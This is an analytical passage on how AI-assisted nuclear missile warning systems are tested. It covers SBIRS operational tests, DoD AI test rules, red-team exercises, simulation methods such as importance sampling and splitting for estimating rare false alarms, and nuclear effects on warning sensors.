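This is fairly weak evidence about China's actual procedures. Engineers would probably publish research on sensor fusion whether or not commanders also required separate confirmation, and a secret rule might never appear in public journals. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot judge this with high confidence. They would take it as a sign of dual phenomenology if China used "dual algorithms", with a separate AI assessment for each type of sensor, or treated fused verdicts as only advisory.

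### Looser rules in a crisis

NORAD's version of the two-sensor rule was more flexible than Marsh's calculation assumes. According to Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, which is based on discussions with American and Russian experts, strategic intelligence could replace one of the sensors in a crisis.

The cost-based rule supports requiring less evidence in a crisis, but not this much less. If attacks become 100 times as likely, the required likelihood ratio falls by a factor of 100, but dropping the radar in the earlier example reduces the likelihood ratio by a factor of 980. Officers would tell the president "high confidence" in both cases, although the chance of a false alarm would rise from about 0.5% with both sensors in calm years to 5% with a single sensor in a crisis.

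NORAD treated unexplained sensor outages as signs of attack, which had some logic because missing data can be evidence. Before Pearl Harbor, the Japanese fleet stopped using its radios, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* finds that this silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread. According to Copple, an American intelligence officer assumed the silent carriers were still in home waters.

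But sensors also break down for ordinary reasons. Suppose an enemy would disable a particular sensor in half of all attacks, and the sensor also fails without explanation about five times a year. An outage would have a likelihood ratio of about 5,000, which gives roughly a 9% chance of attack in a crisis where the expected rate is one attack a year. Yet under the rules Blair describes, intelligence and an outage could together justify high confidence even if no sensor had detected a missile.

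Russia's reported procedures include one way to limit this risk. According to a book edited by Podvig, which Barrett and colleagues quote, Russia's system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, but in that case it may apply stricter criteria and track the targets for longer. These steps make up for some of the missing evidence, but they take time.

Blair's account dates from 1993, and NORAD may have changed its rules since. The passages of SI 534-16 that Hayes quotes describe dual phenomenology only in terms of infrared and radar, though Strategic Command deleted parts of the instruction before releasing it.

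AI could bring back the older practice without anyone deciding to. In its 2026 request, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for a tool that merges intelligence reports with sensor data and gives a confidence score. If intelligence about a crisis had already raised that score, a commander who also adjusted for the crisis would count the same evidence twice. If the crisis made attacks 100 times as likely as in calm years, counting it twice would make a warning with a 95% chance of being real seem 99.95% certain.

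## What can military tests and red-team exercises establish?

Engineers first check a new warning system against its technical requirements in developmental tests. Military crews then run it in operational tests, under conditions close to ordinary service. An operational test is more likely to reveal that a commander is counting intelligence about a crisis twice. A laboratory test of the software would not show this mistake, because it lies in how a person uses the software's score.

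The Air Force's own test center, AFOTEC, ran the operational tests of the SBIRS satellites and their ground stations. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approved the test plans and wrote its own assessments.

### How a warning system enters service

DOT&E's *SBIRS High*, from the office's fiscal 2016 annual report, describes the testing of a new ground system, Block 10. Operational crews had already run it for 14 days to show it was stable, according to C4ISRNET. The contractor and the Air Force program office then tested it from January to May 2016, and AFOTEC ran the operational test from June 12 to August 30. During the operational test, crews also used Block 10 in a trial period while the legacy ground system kept running. Testers observed how Block 10 handled real events, replays of recorded events and simulated sensor data. The Air Force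 accepted it in December.

Strategic Command has to approve the data separately. Under the instruction that Hayes analyzes, a Strategic Command office certifies SBIRS data for the network that carries strategic warnings to national leaders, and review boards control changes to that network. DOT&E reported that Strategic Command would use the results of a two-week operational test in 2012 for its certification.

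Acceptance standards have sometimes been permissive. For the first SBIRS ground station, the contractors aimed for "at least equal or better performance than the previous system", according to SpaceNews. The station became the primary warning site in December 2001. The Air Force later closed the last of the four old ground centers, which saved money but removed the old system as a live comparison.

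### What a few months of testing can prove

DOT&E's *SBIRS*, from the fiscal 2019 report, says the next ground system, Block 20, performed well but missed required thresholds on some measures. The Air Force also could not imitate some current threats during the test. AFOTEC issued its classified report on August 28, 2019, and the Air Force accepted Block 20 the next day, before DOT&E published its own evaluation.

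The error rates from these tests are secret, but the test dates limit how much the real missile events could have shown about those rates. The table assumes 300 events a year, the older figure for US satellites, with no missed launches and no serious false alarms.

| Operational test | Days | Expected missile events | Highest missed-detection rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Highest false alarm rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
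|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 | 12 | 22% | 73 a year |
| Block 10, 2016 | 80 | 66 | 4.5% | 14 a year |
| Block 20, 2019 | 96 | 79 | 4% | 11 a year |

Even a perfect test would therefore not have ruled out a false alarm every month. Such tests can catch a badly flawed system, but they cannot verify the rates that nuclear warning needs. Replays and simulations add cases, but the simulated ones depend on intelligence about foreign missiles.

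Scheduled flights would add little evidence because there are so few of them. In fiscal 2019, the US missile defense network took part in four intercept tests and four test flights of Air Force ICBMs, according to DOT&E. Collecting the 299 launches needed to support a claim of 99% detection would take about 37 years at that rate.

Testers can get more from each event by combining stages of testing. Data from Block 20's developmental tests covered 74% of the operational measures and saved an estimated 37 days. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes greatly reducing, or even eliminating, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. But AFOTEC's *DSP/ALERT Ground Consolidation* (1998), an early assessment of SBIRS, warned that schedule pressure could lead managers to combine or shorten developmental tests, which "must be strictly avoided". Early data are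 also weaker evidence about the final software if developers have since retrained a model.

### The rules for AI

In 2023 a National Academies committee reviewed how the Air Force tests AI and urged the service to develop methods specifically for AI, including red teams. The main rules are now in the Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI in all the armed services. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, during development.

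The manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. These data must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also try to deceive the model and corrupt its data, and check whether users notice when the model behaves unexpectedly. After the system enters service, testers must support monitoring for changes in the data and reverting to an earlier version.

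These are sensible rules, but they set no maximum error rate. Each program chooses its own targets for measures such as recall (the detection probability) and precision (the predictive value). Precision depends on the base rate, the share of tracks that are real launches, so a test with too many real launches overstates it. Suppose a filter keeps 99% of real launches and wrongly passes 1% of false tracks. Its precision is 99% if half the test tracks are real, but only about 8% at the Space Force's ratio of one real event to 1,200 false ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also notes that technical measures of an AI system may not match its performance in operations.

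The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning because methods for testing them are not mature. The manual would cover a filter trained on labeled tracks, but perhaps not a tool that used a language model to combine intelligence reports with sensor data. The Pentagon appears not to have published a successor, although DOT&E said in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policies and manuals.

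### A smaller test office

DOT&E now has fewer people to enforce these rules. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff, which he said would save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Positions for space and strategic systems fell from 14 to three, then rose to nine. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126, rather than 89, as the starting figure for the office.

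The number of programs DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly for other reasons. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive systems with undocumented faults. A halted support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also lost secure workspaces, which they would need to review a classified warning system.

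Supporters of the cuts say the office had become an obstacle. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) hearing, a senator argued that the reorganization returned the office to its original legal purpose. None of this proves a warning system has passed a weaker test, but programs on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons often receive no DOT&E oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programs were on the office's oversight list in February 2026.

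### When a test causes the alarm

More testing does not always make a missile warning system safer. Six of the eight US incidents of 1979 and 1980 began with test data or faulty equipment, and all six happened during a test, a search for a fault, or a routine check of the communication lines.

NORAD's separate test facility began operating on September 29, 1980. Its computers were equivalent to those in NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters but had no electrical connection to them, so engineers could overload new software there without sending anything to the live displays. GAO thought this separation should prevent another leak of test data like the one in November 1979.

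Other changes dealt with messages leaving NORAD. Besides the new display of outgoing warnings, NORAD added programs that traced each warning through its preparation to check that it matched the incoming data, and NORAD's commander had to release every warning. Hart and Goldwater list further safeguards, including error-detecting codes and monitors that alerted staff whenever an attack message went out. The simplest change was probably the best. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines, so a failed chip could no longer turn a test message into a false attack warning by changing a few digits.

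A separate facility at NORAD would not have prevented the two test errors of March 1980, because they began at a radar and a satellite ground station. In one, an operator mistakenly labeled test data as real, so labels alone are not enough protection either.

A retrained AI component needs frequent tests, which should use the most realistic attack data available. If those data leaked into the live system, crews would find them harder to recognize as false than the random numbers that appeared in June 1980. A one-way connection would reduce this risk by letting the trial software receive live sensor data but send nothing to the warning displays. However, this setup would not test how crews and commanders respond, because they would need to receive the simulated warning.

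### What red teams do

In a red-team exercise, people act as the adversary and try to make the system fail. They can attack different parts of the warning chain.

| Exercise | What the team does | Weakness it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Injected attack | Feeds in a simulated attack, such as a large salvo from an unexpected place | Software drops or merges tracks when there are too many |
| Deceptive signatures | Makes a launch resemble a harmless event, or the reverse | The classifier relies on a feature that an enemy can copy |
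| Corrupted data | Mislabels training examples, or delays and duplicates messages | Software learns the wrong lesson or counts one missile twice |
| Cyber intrusion | Tries to enter the network and change or block reports | Operators cannot tell that someone has altered a warning |
| Crew exercise | Gives crews conflicting, late or missing information | Crews trust a confident score over the sensor readings |

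After the 2016 test, DOT&E told the Air Force to start with cooperative cyber assessments, in which testers and operators look for weaknesses together. These should come early enough for the Air Force to fix the weaknesses before a team posing as an enemy attacks the system. Otherwise, that team may spend its time finding faults that a simpler check would have caught.

Crew exercises can also test combinations of events that software tests miss. For example, a team could stage a computer fault and begin a simulated attack while officers were still looking for the cause. This situation worried Hart and Goldwater after June 1980.

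During exercises, crews usually know that the attack is not real. Under the procedures that Hayes quotes, theater crews can begin a voice report with "exercise, exercise, exercise". This keeps others from dangerously mistaking the exercise for an attack, but it also removes the fear and doubt of a real warning. An unannounced exercise would measure behavior better but could cause the alarm that NORAD's reforms were meant to prevent.

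### Why a list of failures is not an error rate

If a red team fools a classifier in 40 of 100 attempts, the classifier does not necessarily miss 40% of launches, because the team chose cases it expected to be hard. If all 100 attempts fail, the usual statistical upper limit of about 3% on the rate of successful attacks does not apply, because the attempts were not a random sample of attacks. A team with more time or better access might have succeeded.

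The overall missed-detection rate depends on how common each kind of launch is:

Missed-detection rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

Here *w* is the share of launches of each kind and *m* is the chance of missing a launch of that kind. Suppose the software misses 1% of ordinary launches and 40% of launches disguised in a particular way. The overall miss rate is then about 1.4% if one launch in 100 is disguised and 40% if they all are. Testers can estimate both values of *m* by running many variants of each kind of launch, but the enemy chooses the values of *w* in a real attack. The red team has therefore shown that an enemy able to use this disguise could make the software miss at least 40% of its missiles, and an enemy might also know a better disguise.

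Red-team results can be turned into a false alarm rate more easily when the cause is natural, because sensor records show how often it occurs. If a certain reflection appears twice a year and triggers a false alarm 30% of the time, it would cause about 0.6 false alarms a year. That is a minimum for the whole system, since the team may have overlooked other causes.

### Fixing failures and testing again

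A red-team exercise is most useful if developers fix what it finds and testers then check the fix on new cases. If developers retrain a classifier on 40 disguised launches that it missed, it may pass a second test on the same 40 only because it has memorized them. Testers could create several hundred variants of the disguise and withhold 299 of them from the developers. If the repaired software detected all 299, and the variants were a fair sample, testers could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of launches disguised that way. They should also rerun the ordinary cases, because the repair may have made the software less accurate on them.

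Withheld test cases become less useful with repeated use. Each time testers report which cases the software failed, developers learn something about the test and can adjust the software to pass it. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, the independent data should grow over time, which helps if testers add new cases faster than developers learn the old ones.

Two red teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 of these, so about five remain. If only two are on both lists, the estimated total rises to 150. These estimates are usually too low because both teams tend to find the same easy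 failures first. They also do not measure how often any of the failures would occur.

### What an outsider can check

The public reports on SBIRS give the test dates, data sources and broad conclusions, but no false alarm or missed-detection rates. Strategic Command released its instruction with all ten measures of effectiveness blacked out. DOT&E's *FY 2001 Annual Report* mentions a classified annex for the defense secretary and the congressional defense committees, so some members of Congress can see more than the public. Even DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), which names the programs the office oversees, opens only with a military access card.

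Unclassified findings can also be withheld. The main text of AFOTEC's 1998 assessment was unclassified, but when the Air Force released it in 2014, it removed most of the findings as internal deliberations. The remaining text shows some limits of the assessment. The testers worked at the contractor's facility, lacked some scenarios, and could not calculate how dependable the system would be in service.

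An outsider can use DOT&E reports to check whether an operational test came before acceptance, how long it lasted, and whether it used real events. DOT&E also reports whether the Air Force acted on earlier advice. By 2016, the Air Force had dealt with, or made significant progress on, all nine recommendations from 2012. A reviewer with a security clearance could also count the separate launches in the test, confirm that developers never saw the withheld data, and see which red-team failures remained after the fixes. The Pentagon has good reason to keep the list of failures secret, since an enemy could use it to avoid detection. Publishing the number of launches in the test would reveal much less and would let outsiders calculate the strongest claim those launches could support.

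## Can simulation measure errors too rare to observe?

The Air Force's 2019 test of its SBIRS ground software would have included about 80 real launches at the usual rate of missile activity. A computer could simulate millions, along with centuries of the fires and reflections that a satellite might mistake for a launch. Engineers model the sensors and the scenes in view, feed the model's output to the warning software and count the software's mistakes. They can measure very rare errors this way if the model can produce the conditions that cause them.

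Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws cases at random, each kind as often as it would occur in real use. If a false alarm has probability *p* in each case and engineers run *N* independent cases, their estimate of *p* will typically be off by a fraction of about 1/√(*Np*). Getting within about 10% therefore takes roughly 100/*p* runs, enough to produce about 100 false alarms.

| False alarm probability per decision | Runs needed | Computer time at 0.1 seconds a run |
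|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 hours |
| One in a million | 100 million | 4 months |
| One in 53 million | 5.3 billion | 17 years |
| One in a billion | 100 billion | 320 years |

The third row corresponds to one false alarm in 1,000 years for a system that decides every ten minutes. A thousand computers could finish that job in about six days. But a detailed simulation of clouds, sensors and missiles might take a minute per run, and the job would then need about 10,000 years of computer time. (The zero-failure bound needs fewer runs, but it shows only that the rate is below a limit.)

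### Importance sampling

Engineers can save runs by simulating troublesome cases more often than they really occur, then correcting for having done so. Let *f*(*x*) be the real frequency of a case *x*, and *g*(*x*) its frequency in the simulation. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the case causes a false alarm and 0 if it doesn't. After *N* runs, the estimate is:

False alarm probability ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *f*(*x*ᵢ)/*g*(*x*ᵢ)

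If sunlight glints off a cloud in one of every 10,000 real cases but in half of the simulated ones, each simulated false alarm from a glint counts as 0.0002 of a false alarm. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same method for driverless cars, surrounding the car with unusually aggressive drivers and then converting the crash rate to that of ordinary traffic.

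In the bell-curve example used earlier, harmless tracks score 0 on average, and about one in a million scores above the threshold of 4.75. If engineers draw scores from a curve centered on 4.75 instead, about half will exceed the threshold. About 540 draws from this curve then give the same accuracy as 100 million from the original.

That example is easy because a single number describes each track and the shape of the curve is known. Weinberg (2004), in *Estimation of False Alarm Probabilities*, a report for Australia's defence department, also tested importance sampling on a radar detector simple enough to have an exact answer for comparison. Weinberg warns that a good *g* is harder to find for more complex systems. The ideal choice depends on the probability that engineers are trying to estimate.

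A poor choice can also give a wrong answer that looks reliable. Suppose half of all false alarms come from glints and half from burning oil wells, but the simulation almost never samples a burning well. The estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and repeated simulations will give similar estimates.

Newer methods adjust *g* as the results come in. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates in test problems with failure probabilities down to one in 100,000, which is still about 500 times more frequent than one false alarm in 1,000 years. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guaranteed limit on the error from using a finite number of runs, but the guarantee assumes that *f* is right.

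### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting treats a rare event as a chain of more common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the general formula, which for six steps is:

P(false alarm) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1) × … × P(pass 6, given 1 to 5)

If each step has a probability of one in ten, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million.

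Suppose a harmless infrared event, such as a gas flare, becomes a false warning only if it gets through six filters. It must be bright enough, last long enough, move like a missile, match a known missile's profile, show up on a second satellite and pass a final consistency check. Engineers could estimate how often this happens as follows:

1. Simulate 5,400 harmless events and count those that pass the brightness filter. About 540 should.
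2. Save the state of each survivor at the moment it passes, and make ten copies of it.
3. Continue each copy with fresh random noise, cloud and motion, and count how many of the 5,400 copies pass the next filter.
4. Repeat for the remaining filters, then multiply the six fractions together.

Copying simulated events takes about 32,000 runs to reach 10% accuracy, instead of 100 million, if the copies behave independently. Copies of the same event share a history, so in practice engineers need more runs.

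Engineers who test filters separately can underestimate how many events get through all of them, because events that get past one filter tend to be the kind that get past others. Splitting also avoids this mistake, because it tests each filter on the events that passed the previous one. For example, six filters that each stop 90% of ordinary events would let through one in a million if their errors were independent. If each of the last five instead stops only 70% of the events that reach it, about one in 4,100 gets through, or 243 times as many.

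### Searching for the most probable failure

If engineers don't know what causes the errors, they can have a program look for the causes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that controls the random disturbances in a simulation, such as a pilot's maneuvers. The program earns points for causing a failure and loses points for each improbable disturbance. If no failure occurs, it also loses points based on how far it was from causing one. It learns by trial and error to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

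Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X shares some of missile warning's difficulties. Airliners collide in midair about once in 650 million flight hours, the software has well under a minute to act, and pilots may stop trusting it if it gives too many unnecessary alerts.

The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In encounters with three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received the same instruction to climb, so climbing did not increase the vertical distance between them. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

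The 18% is the success rate of the search, which started from situations likely to end in a near collision and then looked for the worst. The chance of a near collision in ordinary flight is far lower. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove a failure is impossible.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for cases where only one fails. In 2,700 searches in each direction, it found 28 near collisions that ACAS X allowed and the older system, TCAS, avoided, and 39 that TCAS allowed and ACAS X avoided. The same approach could search for launches that an AI filter misses and the legacy warning software catches.

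Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) stress-tested commercial driverless truck software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car merging in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
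| AI model trained to generate dangerous errors | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing tended to find similar failures repeatedly. The third method found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and came from much more plausible position errors. None of the percentages is a crash rate for real roads. The 2,000 random runs show only that the crash rate is below about 0.15% per merge, if the assumed errors are realistic.

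Warner and colleagues used sensor errors as large as a safety requirement would allow, rather than errors measured from a real sensor. A sensor that met the requirement should therefore do at least as well. Engineers could do the same in missile warning by simulating the noisiest sensor that the specification permits.

### How regulators came to accept ACAS X

Aviation regulators accepted ACAS X partly on the basis of simulation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers used nine months of radar tracks from across the United States to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. The model draws starting positions and speeds for two aircraft, then moves them forward in time. Engineers simulate millions of these encounters and count the near collisions, where the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100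 feet vertically.

Lee and colleagues give results for three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounters in the set | Near collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000 with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| 5.96 million | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

If every run counted equally, random error in the ACAS X near-collision rates would be about 3%, 0.6% and 2% for the three sets. But the rate doubles from the first set to the second, and the third set's rate is about 50 times the second's, because the sets contain different mixes of encounters. More runs would make each rate more precise but would not show which mix is closest to real traffic. ACAS X had fewer near collisions than TCAS in all three sets, so its advantage depended less on the mix than the rates did.

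Engineers also tested ACAS X in the air. They flew 279 scripted encounters, which they used to check and correct the simulation, and then had airline pilots use the system on ordinary flights for nine months. That trial led to further changes in the alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Test launches serve as scripted trials for missile warning systems, but these systems have had no comparable period of ordinary use under attack.

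### Learned infrared and radar detectors

Research on learned detectors for infrared and radar mostly concerns errors far more common than those that matter in nuclear warning. According to *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), a review of programs that pick out small, distant objects, most recent methods detect over 95% of targets and wrongly mark fewer than 15 pixels per million. Each million-pixel frame could still contain nearly 15 false pixels, and later filters would have to remove nearly all of them. The test sets were also small and contained only a few types of scene.

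Results can change sharply from one scene to another. In a comparison in *SANet* (2026), one network gave no false alarms in a complex infrared scene but many in a similar one. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field* (2025) notes that a radar's average false alarm rate can hide large differences between places. If 1% of locations produced all the false alarms, the rate there would be 100 times the average, and a radar pointed at one of them would perform far worse than its specification.

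The usual way of setting the threshold also limits how low a rate researchers can measure. *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026) sorts the detector's scores for the target-free parts of the test data, then chooses the threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate. With a million such scores and a desired rate of one in a million, the threshold is the highest score, so one unusual echo could move it a long way. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing its neural network with a conventional detector set to a false alarm probability of one in 1,000.

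These tests also provide little information about how much a mistake matters. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) takes a better approach, evaluating learned aircraft detectors by how many simulated flights end in a near collision. A similar test of a missile filter would simulate the rest of the warning chain and count the false alarms that reach senior officers.

### Why the answer may not hold in the real world

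All these methods measure how often the software fails in the simulation model. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving, points out that repeating a simulation reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the model. A simulation that is too easy hides real failures, while one that is too harsh makes engineers waste time on failures that would never happen. Agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either is accurate, since both may make the same mistake.

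A simulation of missile warning may omit the cause of a real-world false alarm. The Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983 came from sunlight on cloud tops, and a simulation without that angle of sunlight would not have produced it. A simulation of the sensors alone would also have missed the false alarms of November 1979, when a simulated attack reached NORAD's live displays, and June 1980, when a chip failed.

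Adaptive stress testing has the same limit because the search can use only the disturbances that engineers give it. A search program that could change digits in NORAD's outgoing messages would probably have quickly found that blank attack warnings could turn into false ones, but engineers would first have had to suspect that the messages could be corrupted.

A similar surprise occurred in collision avoidance in March 2025, when TCAS gave pilots ten false instructions near Reagan National Airport in Washington and three aircraft broke off their landings. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) says that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the alerts to Secret Service equipment for countering drones. The FAA's acting head confirmed at a Senate hearing that Navy and Secret Service tests of such equipment had interfered with TCAS, according to FlightGlobal.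 The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. A model of how aircraft move near each other would not have predicted these alerts, however many encounters engineers simulated.

### Checking a simulation against recorded data

Engineers can check the early steps of a simulation much more thoroughly than the last ones. The Space Force sees about 78,000 potential missile events a year. If these went through the six filters in the example above, about 7,800 would pass the first, 780 the second, 78 the third and eight the fourth. Probably none would pass all six. With a year of recordings, engineers could test the first three fractions well and the fourth roughly, but they would have to rely almost entirely on the model for the last two.

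The stated bound should allow for this. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, 78,000 events a year would produce one false warning about every 13 years. If the true values of the last two fractions could each be three times the estimates, the true rate could be nine times higher, or one false warning about every 17 months. Running more simulations would not narrow that range.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between a simulated estimate and one from real tests into random error in the simulation, random error in the real tests, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the random error in the simulation.

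In their invented example, a driverless car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. They want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data give only 83%, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, the simulated rate rises to 2.9% and the simulator passes. A further 50,000 simulations give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% range of 2.7% to 3.0%. That range covers only random error in the simulation. Adding the permitted gap of two points between the simulated and real rates widens it to about 0.7% to 5%.

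The check doesn't work for very rare errors. If the real failure rate were one in a million, 500 real situations would almost certainly include no failures, so even a simulator that could never produce a failure would pass. Zhao and colleagues say engineers would also need evidence that the simulator's physics is right and that its developers built it well.

Engineers can also compare simulated and real results case by case. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a small number of real tests, simulates the same tests, and uses the average difference to correct the results of many more simulations. For missile warning, engineers could simulate 300 recorded launches and check whether the software gives the same answer for each simulation as for the real launch. Even if all 300 matched, the simulator could still be wrong for 1% of launches. So if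 the software missed only one in 100,000 simulated launches, engineers could conclude only that it misses no more than about 1% of real ones. They could conclude the same from 300 detected launches without any simulation. To claim a lower rate, they would need independent reasons to trust the simulator.

They could instead assume a maximum gap between simulation and reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that assuming a larger gap directly widens the resulting bound. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the gap from sampled states of a system. The limit depends on how closely spaced the samples are and how sharply the system's behavior can change between them. This method suits a machine that engineers can put through its full range of motion much better than it suits a warning network,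 where one failed chip can change the reported number of missiles from zero to 2,000.

### Which errors simulation can bound

| Source of error | What simulation can measure | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise in a sensor | A false alarm rate, even a very low one | Measurements of the real sensor, including rare spikes |
| Sunlight, fires and other natural sources | A false alarm rate for familiar conditions | Recordings that cover all seasons and viewing angles |
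| Known missiles on ordinary flights | A missed-detection rate | Agreement with recorded launches |
| New missiles and decoys | A missed-detection rate for each design that engineers include | Intelligence about designs the enemy may use |
| Failed chips and stray test data | What the system does after a given fault | Whether engineers thought of the fault |
| Nuclear explosions during an attack | How the software handles the modeled effects | Models that peacetime recordings cannot check |

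Simulation can give a useful upper limit for the first three, with an allowance for model error. Like red-team results, it gives no overall rate for new missiles and decoys, because the enemy chooses which to use. Engineers also need maintenance records or operating experience to estimate how often chip and stray-data faults occur.

A simulated rate should therefore come with a list of the causes it includes. Suppose engineers showed that sensor errors would cause less than one threat assessment conference in 500 years. At least two of NORAD's conferences from 1977 to 1983 came from a computer fault or simulated data. If those causes continued at the same rate, they would still lead to a conference about every three and a half years.

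## Do measured error rates hold in war and after nuclear explosions?

Engineers measure most error rates in peacetime, with undamaged sensors and only a few launches at a time. In a nuclear war, explosions would clutter infrared images with hot air, absorb radar signals and expose detectors to radiation, while the enemy tried to destroy or deceive the sensors.

Operators would normally see the first missiles before any warhead exploded, so peacetime measurements are most relevant to the first warning. Nuclear effects matter more for later waves, unless an enemy opens with an explosion meant to blind the sensors. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, shows how a high-altitude burst could blind Russian warning radars. X-rays from the burst would knock electrons off atoms in the air at an altitude of 60 to 80 km, and this ionized layer would absorb the radar signal.

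### What nuclear explosions do to sensors

Most of a nuclear weapon's energy leaves as X-rays. Near the ground, air absorbs them within a few meters and forms a compact fireball. In the thinner air higher up, the X-rays heat a much larger volume, which glows in the infrared.

*Narrow-Band Infrared Spectral Irradiance of High-Altitude Bursts* (Zirkind, 1961) reports measurements from an aircraft during US nuclear tests in 1958. In one test, Orange, a 3.8-megaton weapon exploded at 43 km. Zirkind concluded that the infrared from such a burst was "a serious problem" for missile warning equipment, and mentioned Midas, an early US warning satellite. But the instrument recorded usable data from only one of four explosions. The researchers wanted measurements about a minute after each burst, yet the analysis of Orange stopped at 0.3 seconds because the signal was fading. The results therefore don't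 show how long the glow would hide a missile from a satellite.

Engineers also can't simply extrapolate from smaller or lower-altitude explosions. *Operation HARDTACK*, another report on the 1958 tests, found that a burst at 76 km gave off far more infrared than would be expected from its visible fireball.

Radiation also disturbs the detectors. Spletzer (1992), in *The Delayed Gamma Environment Produced by Exoatmospheric Nuclear Weapons Detonation*, calculates the intensity of the gamma rays that bomb debris emits in space. It falls roughly as 1/(1 + *t*)^1.2, where *t* is the time in seconds since the explosion, dropping to about 1/18 of its starting value after ten seconds and 1/140 after a minute. Repeated explosions would keep it high. With one explosion a second, debris stuck to a satellite would irradiate it about 26 times as strongly as debris from a single explosion would after three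 seconds. Spletzer's model is simple and aims only for the right order of magnitude. *Radiation response issues for infrared detectors* adds that the total dose can damage a detector permanently, while a short pulse matters only if the detector recovers slowly.

Gamma rays appear as noise in an infrared image, and noise can increase false alarms and missed detections at once. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmless tracks score 0 on average, real launches score 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if noise widens both curves.

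| Standard deviation | Launches detected at a threshold of 3 | False alarms per harmless track at a threshold of 3 | Launches detected if the threshold rises to keep false alarms at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.13% | 84% |
| 2 | 69% | 6.7% | 16% |
| 4 | 60% | 23% | 2% |

Software that raises its threshold as noise increases can therefore keep a good false alarm rate while missing nearly every launch.

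Distance protects some satellites from the immediate radiation of a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Snyder, Putney and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* that this radiation would endanger up to about 20% of satellites in low orbit after a burst at 400 km. Electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would threaten many more for months or years. After Starfish Prime, a US test at that altitude in 1962, the trapped electrons had an average lifetime of about a year and a half.

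The main SBIRS satellites are much higher, at about 35,800 km, where a one-megaton burst at 400 km should have no significant effect. By the formula Snyder and colleagues use, the burst's X-rays could still upset the most sensitive electronics up to about 24,000 km away, a range that could include warning satellites in medium orbit. Military satellites may have better protection, but an enemy could use several weapons or explode one closer to its target.

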